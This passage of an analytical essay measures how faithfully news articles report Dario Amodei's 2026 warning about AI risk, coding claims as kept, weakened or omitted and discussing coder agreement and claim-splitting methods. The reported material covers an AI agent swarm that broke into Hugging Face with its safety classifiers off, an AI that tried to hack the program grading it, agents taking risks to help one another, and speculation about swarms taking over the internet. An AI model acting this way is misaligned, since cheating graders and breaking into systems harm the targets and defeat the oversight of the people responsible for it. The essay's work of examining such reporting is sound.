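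Claims 3, 14 and 15 are more important because in them Amodei includes Anthropic in the problem. He writes that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure. Choe's readers learn that a rival's AI broke into another company and that some critics call such warnings hype. They don't learn that Anthropic has had milder incidents of its own, so they could easily think Amodei was warning only about a competitor. Choe does report that Anthropic will let outside evaluators into its offices, which makes this misreading less likely.

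### Which losses were optional

These possible repairs to Choe's article put each loss to the equal-length test:

| Claim | Possible repair | Change in words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "AI has advanced drastically faster since about this summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI" | −2 | Optional |
| 8 | "Amodei said it tried to hack the program grading it", replacing OpenAI's statement about cheating | −8 | Optional, but reasonable |
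| 10 | "A stronger version of the AI swarm that hacked Hugging Face in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | +5 | Optional |
| 3 | "Across the industry, including at Anthropic" | +6 | Optional |
| 9 | "Which did little damage" | +4 | Optional |
| 14 | "Anthropic and others have had milder incidents" | +7 | Optional |
| 7 | "Some agents took risks to help the others" | +8 | Unavoidable |
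| 12 | "Using a botnet and potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" | +13 | Unavoidable |
| 13 | "The damage could keep growing without guardrails" | +7 | Unavoidable |
| 15 | "Every leading company should act as if it were responsible" | +10 | Unavoidable |

The repair to claim 8 would save words, but Choe had a good reason not to make it, because a company's account of what its own AI did wrong is better evidence than a competitor's.

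The repair to claim 10 reconnects the swarm to the July incident. Choe opens with the swarm and gets to Hugging Face much later, so readers can't tell that Amodei was imagining a stronger version of the agents that had already misbehaved.

The repairs to claims 3, 9, 10 and 14 add 22 words in total, but the article need not get longer. Choe mentions the Hugging Face hack twice. Cutting the first mention and moving "on its own" to the second would save 20 words, and the repair to claims 1 and 2 saves the other two. The article would lose only OpenAI's description of the hack as an "unprecedented cyber incident".

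The last four claims would need another 38 words. Calling their omission unavoidable assumes that they matter less than the claims already restored. A writer more interested in the damage could have used 20 of the 22 words for claims 12 and 13. Almost any omission looks avoidable on its own, so a fair test has to compare whole versions.

### What the reporter added

Choe made two additions to Amodei's warning. One is the condition "Without such a slowdown", which is a fair inference from his reasoning.

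The other is the word "leading". Amodei imagines a swarm taking over the internet, while Choe has AI "leading a swarm of agents", as if one system commanded the rest. Choe didn't need to add this, since "a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over" is four words shorter than Choe's wording.

Most of the article's other additions don't change what Amodei said, because Choe attributes them to other people. For example, some researchers object that calling the AI "rogue" may make it sound too human, since it was working on a goal people had set. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, compares what companies are building to Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. If Choe had attributed that comparison to Amodei, it would have been an added motive.

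Later articles quoted more outside experts. Ortutay quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who thinks a takeover is unlikely soon because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places could host a copy. Aguirre suggests in the same article that an AI system could find a way to run on an outside company's computers. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. A coder checking these articles for faithfulness should leave all three opinions out of the count, whichever side they support.

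A writer with expertise can also fill a gap in the source. Sabin reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in which their safety classifiers were off. Amodei's passage doesn't mention this, but readers need it to judge how much the incident proves.

An explanation counts as a change to the source's claim if readers would think it was part of that claim. Ortutay writes that Amodei warned about a botnet, "or a network of AI bots linked together with malware". But the computers in a botnet don't have to run any AI, so "a network of hijacked computers" would have been correct and four words shorter.

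The definition affects how strong one expert's objection seems. Rob T. Lee, of the SANS Institute, told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost little to run because they use other people's devices, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power that somebody can monitor or has to pay for. His objection applies to the whole network if the botnet consists of AI bots, but only to the agents controlling it if it consists of hijacked computers.

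A background claim can be hard to classify when the article doesn't name a source for it. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) opens with a 1951 speech in which Alan Turing suggested that machines might one day take control. Readers will credit that idea to Turing. The article then describes machines as "potentially on the cusp" of superintelligence in the same sentence that introduces Amodei's warning. Some readers will take this description as the reporter's view and others as Amodei's, although the passage giving his two reasons doesn't mention superintelligence.

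### Where two coders could disagree

The most important disagreement would be about claim 11. Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable of taking over" the internet, and Choe wrote that AI "could be capable of leading a swarm" that "could take over". The coding above marks the claim as kept because it treats "could take over" as describing what the swarm would be able to do.

A second coder might mark claim 11 as strengthened because "capable" now applies only to leading the swarm. "Could take over" may therefore mean that the swarm might actually do it, not just that it would be able to.

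| | First coding | Hypothetical second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 4 | 3 |
| Weakened | 3 | 3 |
| Strengthened | 0 | 1 |
| Merged | 1 | 1 |
| Omitted | 7 | 7 |

The two would agree on 14 of the 15 claims, with a kappa of about 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. But a report that gave only the kappa would hide that Choe exaggerated nothing according to the first coding and exaggerated the article's most alarming claim according to the second.

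A third coder might even call the claim weakened, because Choe uses "could" twice, once for whether AI will be able to lead a swarm and once for what the swarm would do. The coders could avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance how to treat "could", or by asking ordinary readers what they think the sentence means.

The reporter could have avoided it too. Two days later, another Associated Press article, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents "might be able to take over the internet". "Might" expresses possibility and "be able to" expresses ability, so coders would have little to disagree about. The clause has 13 words and Choe's has 17, so it would still be shorter if it included "entire" before "internet".

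Other disagreements matter less. A coder who counted only what Choe attributes to Amodei would mark claim 8 as omitted, because the statement about cheating comes from OpenAI. The tally would then be two claims weakened and eight omitted, which would hardly change anyone's opinion of the article.

### What the counts can't show

One article can't show how well journalists in general report on AI, and this pair wasn't chosen at random. The counts can also change as a report is updated during the day. An early Associated Press version left out AI's growing ability to improve itself and mentioned OpenAI's hack only as background, not as one of Amodei's reasons. Under the same rules, that version keeps two claims, weakens one, merges one and omits 11. By mid-afternoon, ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) carried a version with both reasons, which would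 get the same counts as Choe's.

Drawing up the list of claims also takes judgement. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on software that splits sentences into claims, sets four requirements for a good list. Each item should make at most one checkable assertion, and no two items should be near-paraphrases. Together, the items should cover the sentence's meaning and include everyone and everything it names.

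The list of 15 fails the first requirement because claims 7, 9 and 12 each contain two assertions. Splitting them would raise the omissions from seven out of 15 (47%) to ten out of 18 (56%), though neither text would have changed. Using software to split the claims doesn't remove the problem. *CREDENCE* reports that giving language models different instructions for splitting claims created gaps of up to 0.14 between their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

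The list could be much finer. *Averaging Bias* used a language model to divide 4,903 summary sentences into separate claims, with an average of 4.7 claims per sentence. At that rate, the eight sentences of Amodei's passage would yield nearly 40. A finer list would show some losses that the shorter one hides. For example, "about as misaligned", which Choe leaves out, would get its own row. The finer list would also take longer to code and give coders more chances to disagree.

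A list of separate claims doesn't show how they are connected, no matter how finely it divides them. Amodei expects a swarm to become that dangerous within a year *because* AI is advancing faster, so claim 1 supports claim 11. A reporter could keep all 15 claims but present them as unrelated worries, and the article would still get a perfect score.

The counts also weight every claim equally. Suppose another reporter kept 14 of the claims but wrote that a swarm "will" take over the internet, as Gulte wrote of AI in its headline. That article would score far better than Choe's even though it would mislead readers far more.

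A checker could give important claims more weight, but would have to decide which those are. An insurer might care most about the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while a regulator deciding which companies to inspect might care most about the incidents at Anthropic.
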